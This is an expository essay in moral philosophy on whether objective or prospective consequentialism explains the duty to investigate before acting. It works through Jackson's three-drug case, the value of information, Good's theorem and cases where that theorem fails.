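# The duty to investigate before acting: objective versus prospective consequentialism

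## The doctor's choice and three views of what she ought to do

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is, compared with the outcomes of the other acts open to the agent. In its simplest form, it tells people to do whatever will have the best results. People seldom know which act that is, and consequentialists disagree about how much this ignorance matters. According to objective consequentialism, an agent ought to do the act that would in fact have the best outcome, whatever she knows. According to prospective consequentialism, she ought to do the act that is best given her evidence. The disagreement bears on the familiar duty to investigate before acting, for example by running a test, looking again or asking someone. Defenders of prospective consequentialism argue that only a view like theirs can explain why people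 so often have that duty.

### Jackson's case

Most of the recent debate starts from an example in Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill, a physician, can give one of three drugs to her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has concluded from the medical literature that drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson thinks it is obvious that she ought to give him drug A.

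In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) stipulates that drug B is in fact the cure, so drug C would kill the patient. Jill knows that A is safe, but she cannot tell which of B and C is the cure.

### Three answers

Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), distinguishes three views of what a person ought to do, all things considered, in a situation like this. On the objective view, an agent ought to do an act if and only if it is her best option. On the subjective view, she ought to do it if and only if she believes it is her best option. On the prospective view, she ought to do it if and only if it is best in light of her evidence. "Perspectivism" covers views on which duty depends on the agent's beliefs or evidence, including the subjective and prospective views. None of the three requires consequentialism. A rights theorist, for example, could rank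 acts by how well they respect people's rights and then ask whether duty depends on the actual ranking, the ranking the agent believes to be correct, or the ranking her evidence supports.

Zimmerman varies the example so that each view implies a different choice of drug. Suppose that B would in fact be best for John, that the available evidence favours A, and that Jill, who has not attended properly to her evidence, believes C to be best. Then she ought to give B on the objective view, C on the subjective view and A on the prospective view.

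In Jackson's case, the objective view implies that Jill ought to give B and that giving A would be wrong, because B is better. The subjective view gives no clear instruction. Jill believes that the best drug is either B or C, so her beliefs rule out A but don't determine which of the other two she ought to give. A defender of the subjective view can fix this by asking what is best given the probabilities Jill assigns, and then the answer is A.

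The prospective view needs a similar refinement. Zimmerman's first, deliberately rough formulation is that an agent ought to do whatever is *probably* the best option. This fails in Jill's case, because B and C each have an even chance of being the best drug and A has no chance. The case for A is that it is nearly as good as the cure and carries none of the danger. A theory therefore has to consider how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

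### Expected value

Expected value does this. To find the expected value of an act, multiply the value of each of its possible outcomes by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. Zimmerman gives a complete cure a value of 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness (the result of giving no drug) 0, and death minus 100. He also simplifies Jackson's story a little by making the partial cure from drug A certain. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, lays the figures out in a table. Zimmerman letters the drugs differently; with Jackson's letters and Mason's stipulation, they come out like this:

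| Act | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Partial cure (40), certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), even odds | −25 | 50 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), even odds | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0), certain | 0 | 0 |

For drug B the sum is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. The sum for C is the same because Jill has the same evidence about it. The objective view ranks the acts by the last column, where B scores 10 more than A. The prospective view ranks them by the column before it, where A comes first and even leaving John untreated ranks above giving him B or C.

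Little depends on the exact figures, as Zimmerman points out. Suppose that Jill had some evidence in favour of B, and let *p* be the probability that B is the cure. The expected value of giving B is then 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 100, which exceeds the 40 for A only when *p* is greater than 14/15, or about 93 per cent. The value of John's death could also be quite different. At even odds, A has the higher expected value as long as his death is worth less than 30, and nobody would rate it anywhere near that high.

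Zimmerman's own term is "expectable" value. Littlejohn explains in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty* that expected value combines the actual values of outcomes with their probabilities, while expectable value also allows for the agent's uncertainty about how good or bad the outcomes are. Jill has no doubt about how good or bad each outcome would be, so the two values are the same in her case.

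### Why the case troubles the objective view

An objectivist can deal fairly easily with ordinary ignorance. Suppose Jill's evidence, instead of being evenly balanced, strongly suggested that C was the cure and B the poison. She gives C, and John dies. Most people would say that she did what she ought to have done. In Littlejohn's account, the objectivist replies that Jill should not have given C but has an excuse, because she was trying to do what was best and had every reason to think she was.

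G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who gave the objective view its classic defence in 1912, took this line. He held that when an act turns out badly through an accident no one could have foreseen, the agent acted wrongly but does not deserve blame. He saw that the same difficulty arises before the act, when someone asks which of several courses to choose. Moore thought we may be justified in saying that she ought to choose the one she has every reason to think best, even though this may not be true, because people are often justified in saying something that is very probably true but turns out to be false.

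That reply fails for Jill. She knows that either B or C will cure John completely, which is better than a partial cure, though she doesn't know which drug it is. She therefore knows that A is not objectively best and that, on the objective view, giving it is wrong. The probability that she ought to give A, in Moore's sense of "ought", is zero. Nor can she defend giving A by saying that she was trying to do what was best. If she wanted the greatest chance of doing the objectively right act, she would pick B or C at random, with an even chance of acting rightly and an even chance of killing a man over a skin complaint.

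Hardly anyone thinks she should do that. Zimmerman expects that even Moore would give the safe drug. He argues from this agreement, using the idea of a conscientious person, who wants to do what she ought and would not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious doctor in Jill's place would give A. But if the objective view were true and she accepted it, she would then be deliberately doing what she believed to be wrong. Zimmerman concludes that the objective view is false.

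Mason, herself a prospectivist, thinks the example is not an argument on its own. She cites the objectivist Fred Feldman, who discussed a case with the same structure and still held that the doctor ought to give the drug that would actually be best. Spelman (2017), in *Review of "Ignorance and Moral Obligation", by Michael J. Zimmerman*, observes that Zimmerman offers no argument for his premise about conscientious people. A convinced objectivist could keep her theory and give up the premise, and Spelman worries that the two sides would then be at an impasse.

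Smith challenges the premise in another way. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may sometimes *risk* doing wrong. Suppose, then, that Jill's evidence makes it 99.998 per cent likely that the objective view is correct, and hence that giving A is wrong. She should still give A, since the alternatives are so dangerous. Smith sees no reason why a conscientious person may do what is almost certainly wrong to protect her patient, yet may not do it when she is certain it is wrong. This seems a serious objection. It weakens the inference from the judgement that Jill should give A to the falsity of the objective view, though it does not challenge the judgement itself. The objectivist still has to explain what sort of "should" this is, if it is not the "should" of moral duty.

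### How the debate developed

The dispute is much older than the Jill example. Two years after Moore's defence, Broad (1914) contrasted Moore's reliance on the actual results of actions with Bertrand Russell's theory, which brought in their probable consequences. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard made the most influential early attack on the objective view in a 1932 lecture, now in his *Moral Writings* (2002). He argued that if duty depends on the facts, nobody can ever know that she has a particular duty, because nobody can be certain that an act will have its intended effect. He also described a driver coming out of a side road on to a main road. On the objective view, the driver has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic, so if the road proves empty he should conclude that he had no such duty. Prichard thought this absurd. Slowing down is a kind of insurance for other people,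 and the driver has a duty to provide it even if the road turns out to be empty.

Prichard's lecture persuaded W. D. Ross to give up the objective view, which he had accepted in his best-known book in 1930. On that view, a man who promised to return a friend's book and posted it carelessly did the right act if it happened to arrive, while a careful man whose parcel went astray did not, although the careful man's conduct was morally better. Ross (1939), in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, called Prichard's reasoning conclusive and argued that a man ought to do what it would be reasonable for him to do if he wanted to do his duty, which depends on what he thinks likely. Zimmerman replies that arguments of this sort, even where they tell against the objective view, do not establish the subjective one. If Jill threw a cloth over the drugs and picked one blindly, she would act unreasonably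 even if she happened to pick the cure, but a prospectivist can say that too. Zimmerman also objects, as Spelman reports, that the subjective view leaves no room for people to be wrong about what their duty is.

In 1980 Donald Regan introduced a case with the structure that Jackson's 1991 doctor example later made famous. Two agents each have a button. If both push, or neither does, the result is worth 10; if only one pushes, it is worth 0. One of them can instead override the arrangement, which yields 9 whatever the other does. If she thinks the other is equally likely to push or not, then pushing and not pushing each have an expected value of 5. She should override, although she knows that one of her other choices would turn out better. Regan's examples also changed Zimmerman's mind. According to Littlejohn, he had leaned towards Moore's side in earlier work. He then came to defend expected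 value as the measure of duty, first in Zimmerman (2006), *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, and at greater length in his 2008 book.

Jackson and Zimmerman agree about Jill but hold different theories. Jackson's theory uses the agent's actual beliefs. Mason quotes his demand that an ethical theory include "a story from the inside of an agent", on the ground that nothing can guide a person's action unless it is in some way present to her mind. Zimmerman's theory uses the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants, whether or not she has them. The two theories can give different answers when a doctor misreads the literature and becomes confident, for no good reason, that C is the cure. A theory based on her actual beliefs may require her to give C, but Zimmerman's does not. Spelman explains that in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), Zimmerman responded to an objection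 of Smith's by narrowing the relevant evidence from what is available to the agent to what she possesses.

In all these versions, Jill has to choose with the information she already has. Jackson says that she has no way to tell B from C. Doctors are usually in a better position. Mason imagines Jill discovering afterwards that B was the cure because of John's blood type, and a doctor can order a blood test before she prescribes. If Jill could order one, it seems obvious that she should. The question is whether the objective view can explain why, since it holds that she ought to give B whether or not she can identify it.

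## Why the objective view seems never to require checking first

Suppose that Jill can order the blood test, which is certain to show whether B or C is the cure, and that she will then give John the right drug. The test's only drawback is that John's skin goes on troubling him while they wait for the result. Suppose this delay reduces the value of the outcome by 4 on Zimmerman's scale, where a complete cure is worth 50. Testing first and then giving the cure is therefore worth 50 − 4 = 46.

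| What Jill does | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gives B | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Gives C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| Tests, then gives the cure | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The prospective view ranks these options by the last column, so Jill ought to test. The objective view ranks them by the column that matches the facts. Since B is in fact the cure, giving B at once is worth 50 and testing first is worth 46. Zimmerman extends the objective view from duty to wrongness, so that an act is wrong if and only if the agent has a better option. On this view, Jill would act wrongly by ordering the test.

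Jill cannot know that B is the cure, but this makes no difference on the objective view. Zimmerman uses "option" to mean an act that is within the agent's control. Jill can give John a dose of B as easily as she can order a test, so giving him B is one of her options.

Jill does know that whichever of B and C is the cure, giving that drug scores 50 and testing scores 46. So she can work out, without knowing which drug is best, that testing is not the best thing she could do.

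### The general result

The same holds for any agent who must choose among several acts and could investigate first. Call each way the world might be, for all she knows, a state. For any state *s*, let *M*(*s*) be the value of the best act open to her now if *s* is the actual state, and let *c* be the value lost by investigating. After investigating, she will do one of those same acts, and none of them has a value above *M*(*s*) in *s*. Investigating and then acting is therefore worth at most *M*(*s*) − *c*.

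In every state *s*, including the actual one, investigating first yields at most *M*(*s*) − *c*, where *M*(*s*) is the value of the best act in *s* and *c* is the value lost by investigating. If *c* is greater than zero, investigating is never objectively best. If *c* is zero, investigating ties with the best act when it leads Jill to that act and does worse when it doesn't. Jill's perfect test yields exactly *M*(*s*) − *c*, and a test that sometimes misleads her can never yield more.

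If the test were free and its result instant, testing and then giving B would be worth 50, exactly as much as giving B on a guess. The objective view would then permit Jill to test but not require it. Yet a free and perfect test looks like the clearest case of a duty to check. Most people would think that a doctor who skipped it and guessed had behaved disgracefully, even if she guessed right.

Prospectivism avoids this result because it compares averages over all the states. Without the test, Jill cannot tell whether B or C is the cure, so she has to give the same drug in both states, and the highest average she can get is 40. With the test, she can give B in one state and C in the other. On the objective view, being able to vary the drug adds no value, because only one state is actual and in that state she needs only one drug.

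### Two assumptions

The proof assumes that the best act is already open to the agent, and that waiting does not open a better one. This is often false. For example, a surgeon may not have enough control to put a needle into a small tumour without a scan. The scan is then part of how she does the best act, and an objectivist can say that she ought to order it. Jill's position is different because giving B takes no special skill or knowledge. If an objectivist said that Jill cannot "give the cure" because she doesn't know which drug it is, and that giving B is therefore not one of her options, the objectivist could no longer say that she ought to give B.

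The proof also assumes that investigating changes only what the agent knows, but real tests often have other effects. John's blood test might reassure him, or the record of it might help other doctors to cure other patients. The objective view counts these benefits in full. If the record would save a later patient's life, testing John could be objectively best, and for the same reason researchers could have an objective duty to run a clinical trial. Jackson's case contains no such benefits, yet it seems that Jill ought to test anyway, for John's sake. Some objectivists would also dispute how the proof compares her options, arguing that the comparison should include what Jill would do later if she did not test.

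### The argument from the verdict that Jill ought to test

To turn the proof into an argument against the objective view, a critic has to add a verdict about Jill.

1. Jill ought to order the test before she gives John any drug.
2. If the objective view is true, it is wrong to do an act when a better one is open.
3. Giving B at once is open to Jill and is better than ordering the test first.
4. So, if the objective view is true, it is wrong for Jill to order the test.
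5. So the objective view is false.

Premise 2 states part of the objective view and premise 3 comes from the figures, so only premise 1 still needs support. Many philosophers, not only consequentialists, accept the general claim behind it. In *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, Swenson starts from the claim that people who will face a morally significant choice often have a moral duty to seek new evidence first, and he defends one family of duty-based theories against the charge that they cannot account for this duty. Ross similarly says in *The General Nature of What Is Right* that someone who sees a decision coming need not act at once on her present opinion, and that what she does after full consideration is likely to be nearer to the objectively right act than what she would do in haste.

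One might still doubt that the "ought" in premise 1 is the "ought" of moral duty. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, warns against inferring a moral obligation too quickly from an "ought", since people ought to keep their elbows off the table only as a matter of etiquette. He suggests looking instead at when we would admit to having violated a moral obligation. Suppose a doctor gives her patient the drug that her evidence strongly favours, and the patient dies from it. She might admit that she failed to do what was best, but not that she violated an obligation.

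Jill's case passes this test fairly easily. Suppose she orders the blood test, gives John B, and then hears from him that he would have been better off if she had given it straight away. She could fully agree without thinking she had violated any obligation. Now suppose she skips the blood test, guesses B and cures him. If John found out that she had guessed, he could reasonably say she had failed in her duty to him, even though the guess only did him good.

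A determined objectivist will still reject premise 1. Feldman, whom Mason cites, holds that a doctor in Jill's original position ought to give the drug that would actually be best, and he could say the same when a test is available. Mason is right that one example will not persuade a determined objectivist. But Jackson's case requires the objectivist to accept a surprising verdict about only one unusual predicament, while the proof requires him to accept a general claim about checking. When checking takes some trouble and the best act is already available, he must say that nobody has a duty to look up a patient's allergies or make sure a gun is unloaded simply in order to choose well. Spelman says that a central reason for leaving objectivism is that it cannot allow that taking unreasonable risks is wrong. Checking is the ordinary way to avoid such risks, so the objectivist's difficulty extends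 to much of everyday conduct.

### Could Jill's ignorance count as one of the facts?

An objectivist might argue that duty depends on *all* the facts, including the fact that Jill doesn't know which drug is the cure, and that this fact counts in favour of testing. In a note in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) finds a problem whether or not objectivists count such facts. If they let facts about what the doctor believes weigh against facts about the drugs, it is no longer clear that she ought to give the drug that in fact cures, which was the intuition objectivism started from. If they exclude all facts about knowledge, then a lack of knowledge is irrelevant to what we ought to do, and, he writes, "it would seem that we never ought to learn anything".

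Kiesewetter resolves the matter for objectivists by holding that if a fact about some state of affairs helps determine whether a person ought to do something, a fact about her perspective on that same state of affairs cannot override it. Under this restriction, the doctor still ought to give the curative drug, though he allows that objectivists can treat facts about knowledge as relevant in certain other cases.

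A medical student is plausibly one of those other cases. Her ignorance of anatomy is a reason to study it, because she cannot operate until she has. Jill's case is different, because the fact that B will cure John already bears on what she ought to do, and her ignorance of that fact is a fact about her perspective on the matter. Under the restriction, her ignorance cannot outweigh the drug's effects. The concession therefore lets objectivists answer the charge that they can never require anyone to learn anything, but it gives Jill no duty to test.

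An objectivist could get the right answer about the test by dropping the restriction and letting Jill's ignorance outweigh the fact that B is the cure. But the same weighing would favour drug A in Jackson's original case, and it is hard to see how the objectivist would then still disagree with the prospectivist.

### The argument from conscientiousness

Zimmerman's premise about conscientious people also leads to this conclusion. He uses it to argue from the judgement that Jill should give the safe drug, but it applies equally to the test.

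1. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong, all things considered.
2. A conscientious doctor who had Jill's evidence and held the correct theory of duty would order the test.
3. If the objective view is the correct theory, this doctor would believe that ordering the test is wrong.
4. So, if the objective view is the correct theory, she would not order the test.
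5. So the objective view is not the correct theory.

Premise 3 follows from the proof, since the doctor can see that, whichever drug is the cure, testing is not best. Premise 2 needs the words "held the correct theory of duty". Without them, the premise might be only that Moore would order the test, and the argument would then show that Moore did not fully believe his own theory, not that the theory was false.

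Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may have to act without any belief about whether her act is right. Jill is in this position when she considers B or C on its own, because for all she knows, giving B could be her duty or could kill John. This does not help the objectivist with the test, because if Jill accepts the objective view, she believes that ordering the test is wrong.

Premise 1 is the weak point. Smith objects that a conscientious person might do what is almost certainly wrong to protect her patient, and so might do what is certainly wrong for the same reason. This objection applies here too, perhaps with more force. By ordering the test, the objectivist doctor would knowingly leave John slightly worse off than he could have been, in order to avoid an even chance of killing him. It is hard to believe that this would show any lack of conscience.

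Littlejohn's *Critical Notice* offers the objectivist another reply. When a doctor in Jill's position says that she ought to give the safe drug, A, she may be stating a conditional duty, one that holds given that she doesn't know which drug is best and that guessing could be disastrous. Littlejohn compares this to the case of an adviser who thinks a student should go to law school but knows the student won't apply. The adviser can conscientiously recommend a good philosophy programme instead, since it is the best course the student is willing to take. An objectivist could likewise say that Jill ought to test *given her ignorance*, while her unconditional duty is to give B.

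The comparison is not very close. The adviser makes her recommendation because the student has ruled out the better course. Only Jill's reluctance to gamble rules out giving B, and on the objective view she ought to overcome it. Littlejohn grants that objectivists would need an account of conditional duty, and that Zimmerman's would not suit them.

Kiesewetter's own argument against objectivism is similar but relies on rationality instead of conscience. It concerns the "ought" that people use when they conclude their deliberations by thinking "I ought to do this". Like many philosophers, he thinks it is irrational not to intend what one believes one ought to do in this sense. In Jackson's case, a rational objectivist doctor would therefore intend not to give A, and would have to gamble on B or C.

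The problem is worse when a test is available. By the same reasoning, a rational objectivist would also intend not to order the test, however little it cost. She would then have to guess between B and C, even though she had a certain way to cure John. Anyone who doubts Zimmerman's premise about conscience may find this version more persuasive. But it assumes that objectivists are talking about the "ought" that concludes deliberation, which some objectivists deny.

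A later essay, *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, argues more generally from the premises that a normative theory can at least sometimes guide action correctly, and that this would never be possible if objectivism were true. Jill's case is odd from this point of view because, under objectivism, she can't know which drug to give but can be sure that she ought not to test. If she acts on that, she gives up her only means of finding out which drug to give.

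### The driver at the junction

The duty to check is just as familiar on the road. Mason imagines driving home in the middle of the night and reaching a junction she knows well. Other cars are rare there, and if one were coming she would probably see it. But there is a small chance she would miss it, and at her speed a crash would probably kill someone. If she doesn't stop, she will be home in time to send an email before the London stock exchange opens, which could save a lot of people a lot of money. Mason then stipulates that no car is in fact coming, so on the objective view the driver ought to speed through.

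Mason's example is close to Prichard's driver, who comes out of a side road on to a main road and, on the objective view, has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic. In a passage Ross quotes at length, Prichard draws a further consequence of this view, that before she reaches the main road, the driver is entitled only to think it *likely* that she is bound to slow down. At Mason's junction, where the road is almost certainly empty, she ought to think that she probably has no such duty. Ross adds that no one would call it right to drive fast round a corner if the driver thought there might quite probably be a car coming the other way, even if there were none.

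Prichard's lecture contains another case that shows how little care matters on the objective view. In Prichard (1969), *Obowiązek i nieznajomość faktów*, a Polish translation of the lecture, the speaker sees a man who appears to have fainted and wonders whether a shout would revive him. If the man really has fainted and a shout would revive him, shouting may be a duty even for someone who believes the man is only asleep and shouts out of spite. A more careful passer-by might bend down first to check whether the man was asleep. On the objective view, this passer-by would have acted wrongly if the delay did the man any harm at all.

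The driver's case differs from Jill's because slowing down can be objectively best. It gives the driver time to look, but it also makes a collision less likely if a car is coming, and that second effect alone can be enough. Prichard compared slowing down to insurance, which does pay off in some states of the world. An objectivist who slows down can therefore say that she is avoiding a small risk of doing something terribly wrong. Jill's test is not objectively best in any state, and an objectivist who orders it knows this, so she cannot say that it might turn out to have been her duty.

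Suppose stopping at the junction is worth 0, getting home in time to send the email is worth 5, and a fatal crash is worth −10,000. If the chance of a crash is one in a thousand, the expected value of speeding through is 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −5, so on the prospective view the driver ought to stop, even though the road is empty. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected value would be about 4, and she would have no duty to stop.

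## How prospectivism explains when to check and when to stop

The driver ought to stop if the chance of a crash is one in a thousand, but has no duty to stop if it is one in ten thousand. Prospectivists explain other duties to check in the same way, without adding a rule about caution or diligence to their theory. Investigating is one of the acts open to the agent, and she ought to do it when, on her present evidence, investigating and then choosing has a higher expected value than anything else she could do.

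### What a test is worth

The value of information is the amount by which it raises the expected value of the later choice, before subtracting any loss from getting it. Without the blood test, Jill's best choice is drug A, worth 40. With a perfect test, she will give John the cure, worth 50. The information is therefore worth 50 − 40 = 10, and she ought to order the test if and only if the loss from testing is less than 10. In the earlier example, the delay reduced the value by 4, so she ought to order it. If a longer wait raised the loss to 12, testing would be worth only 38, and Jill ought to give him A straight away. Insisting on the test would then be wrong, even if it looked careful.

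The test causes pain and delay, and it costs money. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that an agent who gathers evidence also gives up whatever else she could have done with that time. If Jill could spend the same hour on a patient with pneumonia, she has to compare the test with that too.

A test is also worth less when the safe option is better, so people with a decent safe option have less reason to check. If Jill didn't have drug A, her best choice without the test would be to give no drug, which is worth 0, and the same perfect test would be worth 50.

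### Tests that can be wrong

Suppose the test gives the right answer with probability *p*, whichever drug is the cure. If Jill follows the result, the drug she gives John has probability *p* of being the cure. Giving it is worth 150*p* − 100, as before, which beats drug A only when *p* is above 14/15, or about 93 per cent.

| Accuracy of the test | Value of following the result | Jill's best choice after the result | Value of the information |
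|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | Follow it | 10 |
| 99% | 48.5 | Follow it | 8.5 |
| 95% | 42.5 | Follow it | 2.5 |
| 90% | 35 | Give A | 0 |
| 50% | −25 | Give A | 0 |

At 95 per cent accuracy, the test adds 2.5 to expected value, so Jill ought not to order it if the delay would subtract 4. For the test to be worth that delay, it has to be more than 96 per cent accurate.

The duty to check lapses when no result would change the choice. A test that is 90 per cent accurate would take Jill from having no idea which drug is the cure to being 90 per cent sure. But a one in ten chance of killing John is still far too high, so she would give him A whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing even if it is free.

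This assumes that Jill can run only one test. Suppose she can run two 90 per cent tests whose errors are independent, and she plans to follow them if they agree and to give A if they don't. They will both be right 81 per cent of the time, both be wrong 1 per cent, and disagree the other 18 per cent. The plan's expected value is 0.81 × 50 − 0.01 × 100 + 0.18 × 40 = 46.7, which is 6.7 more than giving A without testing, although either test alone would add nothing. Jill therefore has to compare whole plans of inquiry, because if she judged each test on its own, she would never run the first.

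The same arithmetic shows when she should stop. Suppose she has run two 95 per cent tests and both point to B. She should now be about 99.7 per cent confident that B is the cure, which makes giving it worth about 49.6. A third test on its own would be worth nothing, because a contrary result would only bring her back to 95 per cent, and she would still give B. A certain cure is worth 50, so even unlimited testing could add no more than about 0.4. She ought to stop unless further testing has almost no drawbacks.

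Jill stops here without being certain, and Pettigrew thinks most inquiries end this way. He adds that someone may rightly abandon an inquiry that was worth starting, because the costs have risen, the stakes have fallen or a cheaper method has turned up. His example is a detective searching through a day's security footage when she learns that DNA testing is much cheaper than she had thought.

A non-consequentialist moral theory can use the same calculation. Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, imagines a manager who must lay off one of two employees, Max or Mina. Justice favours laying off the less productive one, but she has little idea which that is. He scores a just choice at 0 and an unjust one at about −1, so an uninformed choice is worth about −0.5. An inquiry that is 99 per cent accurate raises this to about −0.01, and the manager ought to make it. The numbers measure injustice,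 and Lee-Stronach thinks duty-based theories can use them without giving up their main commitments.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice, provided that the agent will update and choose rationally. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found an earlier version in two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Pettigrew credits the first published proof, from 1931, to the philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

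Let *a* stand for the acts open to the agent and *e* for the possible results of the inquiry, exactly one of which will occur. *P*(*e*) is the probability she now gives to result *e*, and EV(*a* | *e*) is the expected value of act *a* given that result. The value of the information is

V = Σₑ *P*(*e*) · maxₐ EV(*a* | *e*) − maxₐ EV(*a*)

The first term is the value of the best act after each possible result, averaged over those results. The second is the value of the best act without the inquiry. The theorem is that V is never negative.

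The proof is short. Let *a*₀ be the act that is best without the inquiry.

1. After any result *e*, the agent can still do *a*₀, so the best act is then worth at least as much as *a*₀: maxₐ EV(*a* | *e*) ≥ EV(*a*₀ | *e*).
2. Multiply both sides by *P*(*e*) and add over all the results: Σₑ *P*(*e*) · maxₐ EV(*a* | *e*) ≥ Σₑ *P*(*e*) · EV(*a*₀ | *e*).
3. The right-hand side is the average value of *a*₀ over the possible results, which is its expected value now, EV(*a*₀). Since *a*₀ is the best act without the inquiry, this equals maxₐ EV(*a*).
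4. So V ≥ 0.

V is positive if some result with a probability above zero would leave *a*₀ no longer one of the best acts. The 90 per cent test has no such result, and V is zero.

Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that free evidence will lead to a better outcome. Pettigrew gives an example in which true evidence leads to a worse one. Someone can stay in, which is worth 8 whatever the weather, or go out, which is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is raining. She thinks the three equally likely, so going out has an expected value of 7 and she would stay in. She then learns that it is either sunny or windy. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes out, but it turns out to be windy and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had without the information. Yet if the only other thing she could have learned was that it was raining, then before she looked, looking was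 worth about 9.3 on average, against 8 for staying in without looking.

For a prospectivist who measures acts by expected value, the theorem implies that an agent may always check if checking is free, and that she has a duty to check if she might learn something that would make her choose differently. On this view, Jill has a duty to run the free and perfect test, whereas the objective view only permits her to run it.

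### Where the theorem fails

The proof depends on using expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice allows people to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, both calculations start with the value of the worst possible outcome and add each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. In expected value, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. In Buchak's theory, it is a function of that probability. In their main example the function squares the probability, so an improvement with an even chance gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half.

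Suppose Jill thinks about risk in this way and can order a free test that is inconclusive nine times in ten. When it points to a drug, it is right 97 per cent of the time. Following such a result would be worth −100 + 0.97² × 150, or about 41.1. Giving A is worth 40, so she would follow the result. But before the test, she faces a 90 per cent chance of giving A, a 9.7 per cent chance of curing John and a 0.3 per cent chance of killing him. On Buchak's theory this prospect is worth −100 + 0.997² × 140 + 0.097² × 10, or about 39.3. That is less than the 40 from giving A at once, so Jill should refuse the free test. Measured by expected value, the test is worth 0.55 and she should accept it.

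Before the test, the complete cure is an unlikely bonus, and squaring its probability gives it almost no weight. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes refusals like this to the risk of misleading evidence, which the chance of helpful evidence does not always offset. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that someone who made a plan and stuck to it would avoid the problem. Jill could resolve to give A whatever the result, but then she would have no reason to order the test.

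Some philosophers think that refusing free evidence is so plainly irrational that it refutes theories like Buchak's. Refusing is less clearly irrational when the evidence would lead a doctor to give up a safe drug for a small gain. Prospectivists don't have to settle this. According to a review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman holds that an agent ought to choose her "best bet", which is often, but not always, the act with the highest expected value. In any case, the perfect test is worth 10 on both theories, since John is then certain to be cured.

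The proof also requires the agent to be certain that she will respond to the evidence properly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that a sensible person won't be certain of this, since people often make well-known errors of reasoning. Suppose someone offers Jill the free 90 per cent test. If she reasons well, she will give A whatever the result, and the test will do no harm. But suppose there is a probability *q* that she will mistakenly follow the result. Following it is worth 35 instead of 40, so accepting the test lowers the expected value of her choice by 5*q*, and she ought to refuse it.

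Neth also shows that this can happen when the evidence is useful. Ann can bet on heads or tails for the second of two flips of a coin that may be biased. She can decline, make a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Without more information, declining is at least as good as any bet. If she sees the first flip and reasons well, she will think the coin two-thirds likely to land the same way again and make a moderate bet, which wins about 33 cents on average. But she might overrate the evidence, become 90 per cent confident and make the reckless bet, which loses $2 on average. If she thinks the chance of this is more than one in seven, she should decline to see the first flip. Neth suggests that some people who refuse medical tests may be reasoning in a similar way. A blood marker that has risen but is still in the normal range can look like a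 worrying trend and lead to needless further tests.

Prospectivists can disagree about whether an agent's expected errors affect her duty. Littlejohn reports that Zimmerman thinks present duty depends on what the agent could do later, even if she would do something else. On that view, Jill can't excuse herself from a useful test just because she expects to misuse it.

Having information can also be harmful. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would prefer the novel, for its suspense, but she could first find out who the villain is. If she did, she would enjoy the novel less and would choose the biography instead. Finding out would take no time or effort, but she is better off not knowing. Similarly, John's blood test might reveal an incurable illness that he would rather not know about.

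Other kinds of checking destroy the thing the agent is checking. Skyrms recalls a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry. The theorem does not cover these cases, because its proof assumes that learning the answer changes only the agent's beliefs. They cause little trouble for the prospective account, which can subtract the harm from the value of the inquiry. Jill ought to compare John's distress with the 10 that the test is worth, just as she does with the delay.

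### Inquiry into moral questions

Jill may know exactly what each drug will do and still not know which outcome is best. The same review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. Drug A is safe and partly effective, while B and C would each cure John completely. To prepare B, Jill must kill a dog, and to prepare C, she must wipe out the last of an unremarkable species of lichen. A moral adviser she trusts tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance and the other would not, but he won't say which.

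A conscientious doctor would give A, as in the original case. A prospectivist needs Zimmerman's "expectable value" instead of expected value to get this result. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (Bykvist 2018) describes Zimmerman's view as making obligation depend on evidence about values as well as facts. If the important sacrifice would reduce the value of a complete cure from 50 to −100, and the other sacrifice would make no difference, the figures are the same as before. Finding out which sacrifice matters is then worth 10. If the adviser would tell her for less than that, Jill ought to ask.

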